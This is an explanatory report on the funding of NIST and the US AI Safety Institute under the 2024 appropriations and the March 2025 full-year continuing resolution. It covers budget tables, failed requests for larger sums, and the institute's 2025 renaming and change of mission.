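# The March 2025 Full-Year Continuing Resolution and Funding for NIST and the US AI Safety Institute

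## What was the AI Safety Institute, and how was it paid for before March 2025?

The Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025, which became law on 15 March 2025, funded the US government for the rest of that fiscal year, mostly at the previous year's levels. It provided up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small federal body that tested advanced AI models, the same limit as the year before.

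AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2024) describes NIST's mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. For example, the accuracy of every mammogram in the country depends on radiation measurements housed in one NIST building, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a set of slides by the acting director of the agency's Program Coordination Office. NIST also publishes standards and guidance, in areas such as cybersecurity, that companies mostly adopt by choice.

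The Biden administration announced AISI in November 2023, during an international AI Safety Summit in Britain and the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In the Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), officials said the institute would focus particularly on evaluating the most advanced models. They also wanted it to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

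In May 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce set out a fuller plan in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. AISI's goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support institutions and coordination around it. The institute planned to test advanced models and systems, write guidelines on evaluating them and reducing their risks, and carry out technical research. The department acknowledged that the science was young, with underdeveloped testing methods and no standardized metrics for the most capable models. The institute had also established a presence in the San Francisco area, partly to recruit, and was to help launch a network with its counterparts in other countries.

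In August 2024 AISI reached agreements with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, so the access depended on the companies' consent.

AISI was only one part of NIST's work on AI. In slides explaining how its AI efforts were related, NIST separately listed a research center with Carnegie Mellon University, several evaluation programs, and its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The $10 million is therefore a figure for AISI alone and doesn't show NIST's total spending on AI.

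Congress had no part in creating AISI, which was created under the President's direction and NIST's general powers. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* had a section headed "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", but the bill never became law. Because the institute had no statute of its own, a later administration could change its name and mission without Congress. The Trump administration did so in June 2025, and by November 2026 the institute had a third name, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

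### How Congress gives an agency money

The federal fiscal year (FY) starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2024 ran from October 2023 to September 2024. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit and spend Treasury money for a stated purpose. An authorization sets up or permits a program but supplies no money. House and Senate rules encourage members to decide these matters separately, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts* explains. Congress can therefore authorize a program and never fund it, but AISI had money before any law authorized it.

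A paragraph in an appropriations act usually grants a lump sum to one account, which may cover many programs. *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* (Riccard and Fiorentino, 2023) defines reprogramming as shifting money from one purpose to another within the same account. Agencies may generally do this unless a statute restricts it, but they need specific permission in law to transfer money between accounts. Congress often wants notice even of reprogramming, for instance when an agency plans to start a new program, which gives the appropriations committees a chance to object.

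The committees also steer the money in advance, through an explanatory statement that accompanies an appropriations act, in which they tell agencies how to divide the sums in the act. Neither chamber votes on the statement and the President does not sign it, so on its own it does not bind anyone. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a 2013 act that provided $500,000 for the FBI to review how it had carried out the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. In the explanatory statement, the committees told the FBI to send Congress a report on the review, including any new evidence. When outside groups sued over what the report left out, a court found that the act did not require the FBI to write one.

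An act can give its explanatory statement more weight by referring to it. The Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024) notes that Section 4 of the FY2024 act gave the statement the same effect as one from a conference committee, which settles differences between the House and the Senate. With such a clause, courts and agencies would probably look first to the statement for what Congress intended. Agencies also have a practical reason to comply, since the same committees will write next year's bill.

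A continuing resolution is a law that keeps agencies funded, usually at the previous year's amounts, when regular appropriations have not passed. The March 2025 resolution lasted to the end of the fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service (2015) observed that continuing resolutions that fund agencies by formula come without such guidance, even when they cover the rest of the year.

### The first $10 million

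The administration announced AISI a month into FY2024, too late for the ordinary budget round. Congress had begun drafting the bill that funds NIST well before then. According to James, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved its version on 13 July 2023, and a House subcommittee took up its own the next day. Congress could realistically add money for AISI only in the final negotiations.

In a letter of 5 January 2024, U.S. Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell, two from each party, asked for $10 million to establish the institute. They addressed Jeanne Shaheen and Jerry Moran, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that handles NIST's appropriation. They based their case partly on American leadership in AI and cooperation with other countries. As they understood it, NIST would use the money to hire experts in evaluating what models can do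 and in red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), to help form a joint center for research on evaluation and safety, and to support a consortium that brought companies and other outside groups into the institute's work.

President Biden signed the FY2024 act on 9 March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year. The explanatory statement allowed NIST up to $10 million to establish AISI. That matched the senators' figure, but it was a weaker commitment than they had asked for, because "up to" set a maximum but no minimum.

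Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, kept the qualifier when he announced the money in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, and called it a "down payment". The four senators dropped the qualifier in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, where they welcomed "$10 million in initial funding". Both descriptions implied that more would follow. Congress had not given NIST an extra $10 million, though a reader of either announcement would have assumed it had.

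### Where the money came from

In June 2024 Szakal presented NIST's budget for the year and described the AISI money as a reprogramming of "NIST base STRS funding". STRS stands for Scientific and Technical Research and Services, the account that pays for NIST's laboratories. The agency's other two appropriations accounts pay for buildings and for programs that help manufacturers.

Two of the accounts also held earmarks in FY2024, meaning money that Congress directs to named outside projects through an agency's account. NIST's budget documents call these "community projects". Earmarks make an account look larger without giving the agency anything to spend on its own work, so the table shows them separately, using Szakal's figures in millions of dollars.

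| NIST account, FY2024 | Total | Earmarks | Left for NIST's own programs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) | 1,080.0 | 222.8 | 857.2 |
| Construction of Research Facilities | 168.0 | 80.2 | 87.8 |
| Industrial Technology Services | 212.0 | 0 | 212.0 |
| All three | 1,460.0 | 303.0 | 1,157.0 |

Funding for NIST's laboratory programs, the part of the STRS account that NIST spends on its own research, fell by a little under 4 percent in FY2024, from $890.5 million to $857.2 million. The account as a whole grew by 13 percent, from $953.0 million to $1,080.0 million, but earmarks within it grew by more than that increase, from $62.5 million to $222.8 million.

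AISI's allowance came out of that smaller sum. If the institute used all $10 million, NIST had $847.2 million for its other laboratory work, $43.3 million less than the year before. NIST had also committed, in line with the act and its explanatory statement, to keep funding for sixteen areas at 2023 levels. These ranged from quantum information science and cybersecurity to pyrrhotite, a mineral that can make concrete foundations crumble. The cuts therefore had to fall on the remaining laboratory work.

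The appropriators may have set the laboratory figure with AISI in mind, and would otherwise have made it $10 million lower. Nobody outside the negotiations can rule this out. But it would have made little difference to NIST's managers, who had a smaller budget than the year before and had to pay for AISI out of it as well.

Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, told the House Science Committee in May 2024 that after its budget was cut, the agency had frozen hiring, reduced its numbers of students and postdoctoral researchers, and scaled back some programs, as Taylor (2024) reported for the American Institute of Physics. AISI was not the cause of these cutbacks, since its allowance was about 1.2 percent of the laboratory budget, which fell by more than three times that amount. NIST's own construction money also fell, from $130.0 million to $87.8 million, while its repair backlog exceeded $1 billion.

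The FY2024 act's cuts extended beyond NIST. Its commerce, justice and science section provided $83.530 billion, which James puts at 1.4 percent below the regular appropriation for 2023. Funding for the Department of Commerce as a whole fell by 2.1 percent. With budgets shrinking, it was much easier for Congress to let NIST spend existing money on AISI than to provide new money.

Because AISI's money came from a general research account, the institute competed each year with every other laboratory program at NIST, and an increase required either a larger laboratory budget or a cut to another program. AISI also received some money from outside the yearly appropriations. In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, a central federal fund for agencies' technology projects, invested in the institute as part of a combined $13.8 million for the Departments of Energy and Commerce (Nihill and Alder,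 2024, *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*). For FY2025 the administration had already asked Congress to raise the laboratory budget from $857.2 million to $975.0 million, with $47.7 million more for AI work at NIST, including the institute.

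## What did the law give NIST, and how much did that leave for the institute?

Congress gave NIST's laboratories $857.2 million for FY2025, the same as the year before, and removed every earmark from the agency's accounts. The commerce title of the *Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025* (2025) does not name the AI Safety Institute, so the institute's share depended mostly on how NIST divided its laboratory budget. The institute could also draw on $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which was separate from the act.

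### How the act set NIST's budget

Full-year continuing resolutions are unusual. The Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025* (2025) lists three others since FY2000, for 2007, 2011 and 2013. In each of those years Congress still passed at least one of the twelve regular appropriations acts, whereas the 2025 resolution covered all twelve.

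Section 1101 funded the government at the amounts in the twelve regular appropriations acts for 2024, including the one that covers NIST, "under the authority and conditions" of those acts. Section 1105 kept the other provisions of the 2024 acts in force until 30 September 2025, the end of the fiscal year. Under these provisions alone, NIST would have received its 2024 total of $1,460.0 million, including earmarks.

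Section 1111 cancelled the earmarks, so 2024 language that set money aside for named projects had no legal effect on 2025 funds, whether it appeared in an act, a committee report or an explanatory statement. NIST would still have kept the money, about $303 million, but it would no longer have been reserved for outside projects.

Congress avoided that windfall by setting the STRS account at $857,159,000 and the construction account at $87,758,000 in section 1301. Budget specialists call such provisions anomalies because they exempt a named account from a continuing resolution's general rule. Industrial Technology Services, the account for NIST's manufacturing programs, had no anomaly, so it kept its 2024 amount of $212.0 million.

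Section 1301 did not single out NIST. It reduced six accounts across several agencies, including NASA and the Department of Justice, and the Congressional Research Service found that the reductions matched the 2024 earmarks. In section 1302, Congress also raised two accounts, including one for information-sharing technology at the Department of Justice, which rose from $30 million to $38.46 million. An increase for AISI could have been about as small and would have needed only one more line. Using a continuing resolution therefore made new money for the institute unlikely but did not rule it out.

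By the time the act became law, nearly half the fiscal year had passed, and two short-term resolutions had funded NIST until then. Under section 1107, whatever NIST had spent since October counted against the full-year amounts. However, Congress left out the spending limits it usually includes in short resolutions to protect its later funding decisions. From mid-March, NIST could plan around a settled total.

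Section 1113 required the Department of Commerce to send the appropriations committees a spend plan within 45 days, by 29 April. The department had to break down the money at least to the level of each "program, project, or activity". This plan mattered more for AISI than the act itself, because Congress had given the laboratories a single sum.

### Flat, or cut by a fifth?

With industrial services unchanged, NIST's total for FY2025 was $1,156.9 million, which was $303.1 million, or 21 percent, below the FY2024 total. Based on these totals, it is fair to say that Congress cut NIST by about a fifth.

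NIST's managers nonetheless described the year's funding as flat. In June 2025 Szakal presented a slide with a chart of the falling total beside the words "Flat funding for NIST research program". The two are consistent because the 2024 earmarks in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) add up to $303,083,000, exactly the amount by which the total fell.

"Flat" better describes the funding AISI could draw on, because the laboratories could never have used the earmarked money. Those hoping for new earmarks in 2025 lost out, but those who had won them in 2024 kept their money because section 1111 applied only to new funds.

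A flat budget buys less each year as pay and prices rise. Federal civilian employees received an average raise of 2 percent in January 2025, and consumer prices rose by about 3 percent in the year to September. At 3 percent inflation, $857.2 million bought roughly what $832 million would have bought a year earlier, a loss of about $25 million, or two and a half times AISI's allowance.

Consumer prices are only a rough guide to a laboratory's costs, and NIST's own estimates of cost growth are lower than consumer inflation. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* estimates that rising costs would add $14.3 million to the STRS budget that year, or about 1.7 percent of funding for the laboratory programs. It assumes no pay rise for 2027, so the equivalent figure for 2025 was probably higher.

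Inflation may not have been NIST's main constraint in 2025. According to Szakal's slides, the agency had about 420 fewer employees by May, after voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff, which would have lowered payroll costs. Uncommitted funds in the STRS account also grew from $51.2 million at the start of FY2025 to $81.0 million at the end. NIST carried all of that money into FY2026, because section 1103 let multi-year funds remain available for their usual period.

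### Did the $10 million limit still apply?

The $10 million in the 2024 explanatory statement was a ceiling, so it did not guarantee AISI any funding. It was also unclear whether the statement still applied for 2025.

The argument that the explanatory statement had lapsed starts with section 4 of the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024* (2024), where Congress gave the statement extra weight only for the funds in "divisions A through F of this Act". The 2025 money came from a different act, which had no explanatory statement of its own.

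The location of section 4 is also relevant because it is in the opening matter of the 2024 law, outside division C, the part that funds NIST and that section 1101 continued. The 2025 act expressly carries over other provisions from the opening matter of the 2024 laws, including section 6 of both, which deals with emergency spending, and section 7 of one, for the legislative branch, but it does not mention section 4.

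The old statements may still have carried some weight in 2025, however. Sections 1101 and 1105 continued the conditions and limitations of the 2024 acts, and a lawyer could argue that these include the way Congress expected agencies to divide the money. Section 1111 offers better support. It cancelled the earmarks in the old statements, which would have been unnecessary if the statements had no bearing on 2025 funds. Because it cancelled only the earmarks, the rest of the text may have kept some force. But this is only modest support, since drafters often cancel things out of caution.

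Section 1113 also refers to the 2024 statements, but only to set the level of detail required in the spend plan the department had to give the committees. The section did not require the department to divide the money in the proportions those statements set out.

On balance, the texts suggest that NIST had no legal duty to follow the 2024 figure in 2025. It had a practical reason to do so, since the committees that wrote the 2024 statement would receive the 2025 spend plan. Saying that the 2025 act provided up to $10 million for AISI is therefore shorthand for an expectation carried over from 2024. The figure does not appear in the provisions that set NIST's budget.

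If the ceiling did lapse, NIST could have spent nothing on AISI or more than $10 million. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) estimated in 2026 that roughly 70 percent of the STRS account is flexible, with considerable discretion for NIST's leaders. So even with a flat laboratory budget, NIST could have proposed more than $10 million for the institute by taking money from other laboratory work, subject to review by the Department of Commerce and the White House budget office.

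### What NIST planned to spend

Szakal presented NIST's plans on 11 June 2025, with less than four months of the fiscal year left. The agency intended to put $10.0 million of its $857.2 million into AI and $8.0 million into quantum information science. Both sums came out of the existing laboratory budget, as AISI's money had the year before.

The slides describe the $10.0 million as money for AI research, testing and evaluation methods, technical guidance and standards, and best practices, but they do not name the institute. NIST later put its entire AI budget for FY2025 at $51.0 million, so the $10.0 million cannot have been all of it.

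The $10.0 million was most likely AISI's allowance under a broader label. The amount and source match those of 2024, and NIST gave the institute's existing base as a similar $11 million in its FY2027 request. But other parts of NIST also worked on AI standards and frameworks, so some of the money may have gone to them.

Spending can also differ from the plan. Agencies report spending mainly as obligations, which are legal commitments to pay, such as signed contracts. The table compares NIST's FY2025 allocations for three fields of emerging technology with its obligations, in millions of dollars.

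| Field | Allocated | Obligated | Share obligated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Artificial intelligence | 51.0 | 38.2 | 75% |
| Quantum science and technology | 62.0 | 60.2 | 97% |
| Biotechnology and biomanufacturing | 41.1 | 40.2 | 98% |

NIST obligated only three quarters of its money for AI, compared with nearly all of its money for quantum science and biotechnology. The budget tables include no explanation for the difference. Staff departures or the institute's change of mission in June could have slowed hiring and contracts, but both explanations are guesses.

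The totals also don't show how much of its money AISI used. The $12.8 million gap is larger than the institute's whole allowance. It is equally consistent with AISI using all of its money while other AI programs fell behind and with AISI using very little.

### The money from the Technology Modernization Fund

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's property and purchasing, announced the TMF money in July 2024. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) lists $10 million of the $13.8 million total for AISI, the same amount Congress allowed the institute, and the rest for a Department of Energy system for nuclear emergencies.

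The fund's money came with a narrower purpose. Federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them, and the fund was paying AISI to help develop one. The work included building evaluation tools, testing models and their safeguards, and writing guidance. As IFP points out, this overlaps heavily with what the institute does anyway, which is a fair reason to count the money as part of its budget.

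Sources disagree on whether NIST has to repay the money from the Technology Modernization Fund. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, described it as a "one-time grant" in an email that Nihill and Alder quoted, while IFP calls it a loan. The fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* lists the project's repayment status as 20 percent, which suggests that at least part of the money was a loan.

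That figure could be the share of the $10 million that NIST must repay, or the share of its debt that it has already repaid. The second seems more likely, because the Technology Modernization Fund's *Our investments* gives a repayment status of "not yet initiated" for a new project that has not yet received any money. That status would make little sense if it described the terms of the deal. NIST had therefore probably repaid a fifth of what it owed, though the fund's entry for NIST's project does not give the total. To the extent that NIST repays the money from later budgets, the fund gave it money earlier but did not increase its total funding.

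It is also not certain which years the money belongs to. IFP spreads it over FY2025 and FY2026, or about $5 million a year if the split was even, but NIST's accounts suggest that the cash arrived sooner. NIST recorded a $5.7 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in FY2024, all of it still unspent at the end of that year, and another $4.3 million in FY2025. The two transfers total exactly $10 million. The TMF is not named in NIST's tables, but the amounts and the agency match, so this is very probably the same money. If so, AISI had access to the full $10 million during FY2025.

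NIST was slow to commit the $10 million from the TMF. The fund listed $5.8 million as obligated around March 2026 and $6.2 million about a month later. The TMF therefore contributed at most about $5.8 million to AISI's FY2025 spending, and probably less, since some of that money was likely obligated after the fiscal year ended in September 2025.

### How much AISI had in FY2025

The table lists these amounts in millions of dollars. It treats the $10.0 million that NIST planned for AI as the institute's money and splits the TMF money evenly over two years, as IFP's account implies.

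| AISI, FY2025 | Laboratory budget | TMF | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allowed or available | up to 10.0 | 10.0 | up to 20.0 |
| Planned | 10.0 | about 5.0 | about 15.0 |
| Spent | no separate figure | at most 5.8 | unknown |

The best estimate of AISI's budget for the year is about $15 million. A third of that was temporary money tied to the TMF project. Actual spending could have reached almost $16 million if NIST used the institute's full allowance and made most of its TMF commitments before October 2025. It was probably lower, given how much of its AI money NIST left uncommitted, but NIST's budget tables report obligations only for AI as a whole.

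## What larger sums were sought, and why did none arrive?

In March 2024 President Biden asked Congress for $47.7 million more for AI work at NIST in FY2025, including the AI Safety Institute. Senate appropriators were willing to allow up to that amount, while House appropriators wanted to cut NIST's laboratories by about $100 million. Congress never resolved the difference, and the full-year continuing resolution kept the laboratories' funding flat, so NIST received neither the increase nor the cut.

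### What the President asked for

The administration sent its request on 11 March 2024, two days after Biden signed the FY2024 act. The request was late partly because Congress was late in completing the 2024 appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service. NIST therefore had to prepare its detailed budget without knowing what it would receive for 2024.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* requested $975.0 million for the agency's laboratories. This consisted of their 2023 funding of $890.5 million, $61.6 million for new work on AI and quantum technology, and about $23 million for rising costs. But the FY2024 act had just cut laboratory funding to $857.2 million, so meeting the request would have required an increase of $117.8 million, of which $33.3 million would only have reversed the 2024 cut.

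The request for the STRS account as a whole, by contrast, looked like a cut because the 2024 total included earmarks, which administrations don't request. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2025 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* puts the decrease at $105 million, or 9.7 percent.

Several figures for the AI money circulated. One, $47.7 million, was an increase for AI research, standards and testing across NIST. The agency divided this work between AISI and a wider program of research, testing infrastructure and guidance, but gave no separate sum for either. NIST's public summary, *FY 2025*, listed investment in AISI first among the purposes of the increase.

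The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, a trade newsletter, reported that AISI would receive $50 million. This was probably NIST's $47.7 million increase, rounded up and credited entirely to the institute. *Department of Commerce*, a chapter of the President's budget, gives a third figure, $65 million for AI work across the department. Most of its description of that work concerns AISI, so it is easy to mistake the $65 million for the institute's budget. If the $65 million included NIST's increase, about $17 million was for other parts of the department. The newsletter also put the department's new AI spending at $76 million, and it is unclear what the extra $11 million covered.

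NIST put its existing AI budget at $35.0 million, so the increase would have more than doubled it, to $82.7 million. The table shows how the agency planned to spend the new money, in rounded amounts.

| Planned use of the increase | $ million |
|---|---:|
| Grants | 14.0 |
| Research and development contracts | 13.5 |
| Pay and benefits | 5.7 |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 5.1 |
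| Other services from outside government | 3.8 |
| Equipment | 2.8 |
| Everything else | 2.9 |

More than half of the money would have gone to outside researchers through grants and contracts. NIST also planned to create 44 positions, raising its AI staff from 28 to 72. The new staff would have included 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists and 10 social scientists. Because they would have joined during the year, NIST counted the 44 as 33 full-time staff for FY2025. It budgeted about $164,000 a year for the most senior of them.

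NIST proposed to measure results by counting the benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) that it evaluated on newly built testbeds. It expected three in 2025 and twelve in 2029 with the increase, and none in any year without it. The forecast of zero deserves some caution because NIST was making a case for money. The agency later reported an AI allocation of $51.0 million for FY2025, well above the $35.0 million base. Unless it had changed what it counted as AI, it funded some of the proposed growth from within a flat laboratory budget.

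### The case for the money

Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, defended the request before the House Science Committee in May 2024. According to Axios (2024), she said NIST was on track to meet every deadline in Biden's executive order on AI, but that it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without additional funding for AISI. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Congress had cut NIST's budget while claiming to compete with China, and that it seemed ready to cut the budget again.

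Locascio's testimony could support either side. NIST was meeting its deadlines with existing money, which gave sceptics a reason to wait. But most of those deadlines were for guidance and reports, which NIST could produce by reassigning staff for a few months, whereas testing each new generation of models is ongoing work that needs permanent staff.

More than 80 outside organizations also wrote to Congress in April 2024 to support funding for NIST's AI work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal* argued that AISI's ability to do impartial research depended on its talent and testbeds, and that the United States was falling behind its allies in expertise on evaluating AI. It pointed to the UK's AI Safety Institute, which had already hired prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal.

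The British institute had started with £100 million, or roughly $125 million, more than twelve times AISI's first allowance of $10 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since the British figure was a start-up sum and the American one was for a single year. By 2025 the British body, now called the AI Security Institute, had about £66 million a year, close to what NIST would have had for all its AI work if Congress had granted the request in full.

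### What the two committees proposed

The House and Senate appropriations committees each approved a bill in July 2024. Both bills included earmarks in the STRS account, so their totals need the same adjustment as NIST's 2024 budget.

The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1,003.0 million for the account. Its report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024), presents this as $28 million more than the President requested. But the committee set aside $245.7 million of this for earmarked projects, which would have left $757.3 million for NIST's own research, $217.7 million less than the request.

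The Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024) reported that the Senate bill would raise funding excluding earmarks by "over 13 percent", which implies about $970 million for the laboratories and roughly $95 million for earmarks. The table compares the proposals with the laws enacted before and after them, in millions of dollars.

| STRS account | Total | Earmarks | Left for laboratories | Change from FY2024 |
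|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FY2024 law | 1,080.0 | 222.8 | 857.2 | |
| President's FY2025 request | 975.0 | 0 | 975.0 | +117.8 |
| House committee | 1,003.0 | 245.7 | 757.3 | −99.9 |
| Senate committee | 1,064 | about 95 | about 970 | about +110 |
| FY2025 law | 857.2 | 0 | 857.2 | 0 |

The Senate committee allowed NIST up to the requested level for AI research, standards and testing, and for AISI by name. It praised the institute's creation and wanted priority given to testing models for risks of large-scale catastrophic harm. The Senate Appropriations Committee went further in its press summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2025 Appropriations Bill* (2024), announcing that it had fully funded the request for AISI. This was an overstatement, because the allowance was again only "up to" an amount and the request had no separate figure for the institute. Still,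 the Senate bill had enough laboratory money to make the increase possible.

The House committee's paragraphs on AI supported AI research within NIST's "core mission objectives", as authorized by three existing statutory provisions, but did not name AISI. AISI had no statute of its own, so this wording could have favored NIST's older AI programs, although the passage did not exclude the institute.

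House appropriators supported some of the kind of work AISI did. They encouraged NIST to keep developing ways to evaluate and red-team AI at the intersection with biotechnology, and they supported screening tools to stop people from using AI to help make dangerous pathogens. They also allowed up to the requested amount for research on "critical and emerging technologies", a category that would normally include AI. But if NIST had used that allowance to add $47.7 million for AI, it would have had to cut the rest of its laboratory work by nearly $150 million.

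### The argument for restraint

The House committee argued for a smaller budget mostly on government-wide grounds. It wrote that Congress had to act at once to reverse unsustainable growth in federal spending, and that agencies should concentrate on their essential missions. It reserved increases for a few national interests, including the fight against fentanyl and American leadership in research and technology. It proposed $198.6 million more for the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, and $32 million more for construction at NIST, but a $45 million cut to NIST's total.

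On this view, a worthwhile program still has to compete with others for a limited budget. The committee named some NIST programs it no longer wanted to support, including greenhouse gas measurement, a climate change center, and a diversity initiative. The AI increase was less than 6 percent of the laboratory budget, so a determined director could have paid for much of it by dropping other work.

Restraint alone does not explain why NIST's research had to shrink, because the committee raised earmarks in the STRS account by $22.9 million while cutting the laboratories by $99.9 million. With about 60 percent of the earmarked money, it could have kept laboratory funding level and paid for the whole AI increase without increasing the bill's total. One can still defend earmarks as a way for elected members to decide where public money goes.

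### Two more modest attempts

Representative Stevens and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked for a further $10 million for AISI, about a fifth as much as the President's AI request. This would have doubled the institute's allowance, but the 2025 law did not include the extra money.

Senators Cantwell and Young, who had helped secure the first $10 million, also tried to write the institute into law. In April 2024 they and two colleagues introduced S. 4178, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July, but the full Senate never voted on it. The bill would have given appropriators a statutory program to fund and made AISI harder to redirect, though it would have supplied no money itself.

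### Why neither spending bill became law

The two chambers were far apart on the whole bill, of which NIST was a small part. By the Congressional Research Service's count, the House committee proposed $81.9 billion for the agencies it covered and the Senate committee $86.2 billion, compared with $83.5 billion in 2024. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which ended a standoff over the federal debt limit, had capped growth in nondefense spending at 1 percent for FY2025. Only a few science agencies stood to gain under that cap, according to the American Institute of Physics' budget tracker, *FY2025 National Institute of Standards and Technology*. Senate appropriators made room for increases by assigning more of the available money to this bill, but the House had not agreed to do the same.

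Neither bill reached a vote of its full chamber. The House bill went onto the chamber's calendar on 11 July 2024 and stayed there (GovInfo, 2024). House leaders sent members home early for the summer after struggling to pass other spending bills. The Senate committee approved its version 26 to 3 on 25 July (Axios, 2024). LegiList's record of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2025* (2024), lists no later action.

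The Computing Research Association wrote in August that nobody in Washington expected a final budget before the November election, and that a clear win for one party would probably delay it into 2025. In September Congress passed a continuing resolution through 20 December. Republicans then won the presidency and both chambers, which gave them a reason to wait. In December Congress extended funding again, to 14 March 2025.

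In January 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still urging Congress to grant NIST's AI request in full when the chambers negotiated a final bill. Its *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) argued that NIST could not carry out its new responsibilities without suitable funding. But President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, his first day in office. NIST had justified the $47.7 million largely as a way to carry out that order, so the request lost much of its stated purpose, and the administration that had made it was no longer in office.

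The negotiation never took place. On 11 March 2025 the House passed the full-year resolution by 217 votes to 213, almost entirely along party lines. Most Senate Democrats opposed it too, partly because it gave the administration more freedom over how to spend the money. But the alternative was a government shutdown, and Chuck Schumer, by then the minority leader, joined nine others in the Democratic caucus to let the resolution proceed. The Senate passed it by 54 to 46 on 14 March. Jeanne Shaheen, who had written the Senate's more generous bill for NIST, voted for the resolution.

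Even without the continuing resolution, a normal budget process would probably not have delivered the full $47.7 million increase unless the House had given up most of its cut. The Senate bill would have allowed the increase, but a deal halfway between the two committees would have given the laboratories about $863 million, barely more than the $857.2 million they received. Negotiators might not have settled on the midpoint, and AI might have done well even within a flat total because both parties cared about competition with China.

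In May 2025 a coalition of outside groups again asked House appropriators for $47.7 million, this time for FY2026. Public Knowledge (2025) and the other signatories argued that the money would help prevent misuse of AI that threatened public safety and national security. They also cited a cut of more than 10 percent to NIST in 2024, which Congress had extended through 2025. That percentage is correct for NIST's total funding, but it includes a drop in construction earmarks. Funding for the agency's own programs had fallen by about 6 percent.

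## Why was the institute renamed in 2025, and did its funding change?

The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025 as part of a shift in AI policy toward national security and American competitiveness. There is no public evidence that the continuing resolution led to the change. The institute's yearly allowance stayed at up to $10 million through FY2026, while its list of duties grew.

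### From January to June 2025

AISI's position weakened within weeks of the change of president. On 20 January, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had been the basis for many of the institute's early tasks, though the revocation did not abolish the institute. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early February, and AISI did not take part in the international AI summit in Paris that month.

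AISI's staff were also at risk because the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, was pressing agencies to cut jobs. The easiest employees to dismiss were those still on probation, which probably included many at AISI because it had done much of its hiring in 2024. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute narrowly avoided major DOGE cuts.

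Some of the institute's work still went ahead. In February 2025, the institute and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, announced a joint research agreement, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In March, Congress passed the continuing resolution, which kept NIST's laboratory budget flat.

On 29 May Axios reported that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Five days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials had apparently considered keeping the word "safety" until shortly before the announcement. Lutnick did not need an act of Congress to rename AISI because no statute had established it.

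### How the mission changed

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. The table compares the duties it listed with those officials gave AISI in 2023 and 2024.

| Area | AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
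| Testing | Advanced models, including their emerging risks | Capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Guidance | Evaluating models, reducing risks, authenticating AI-generated content | Measuring and improving security, helping industry write voluntary standards |
| Foreign systems | Not among the stated goals | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and foreign influence |
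| Work abroad | A network with counterpart institutes | Opposing burdensome foreign regulation, seeking US dominance of AI standards |

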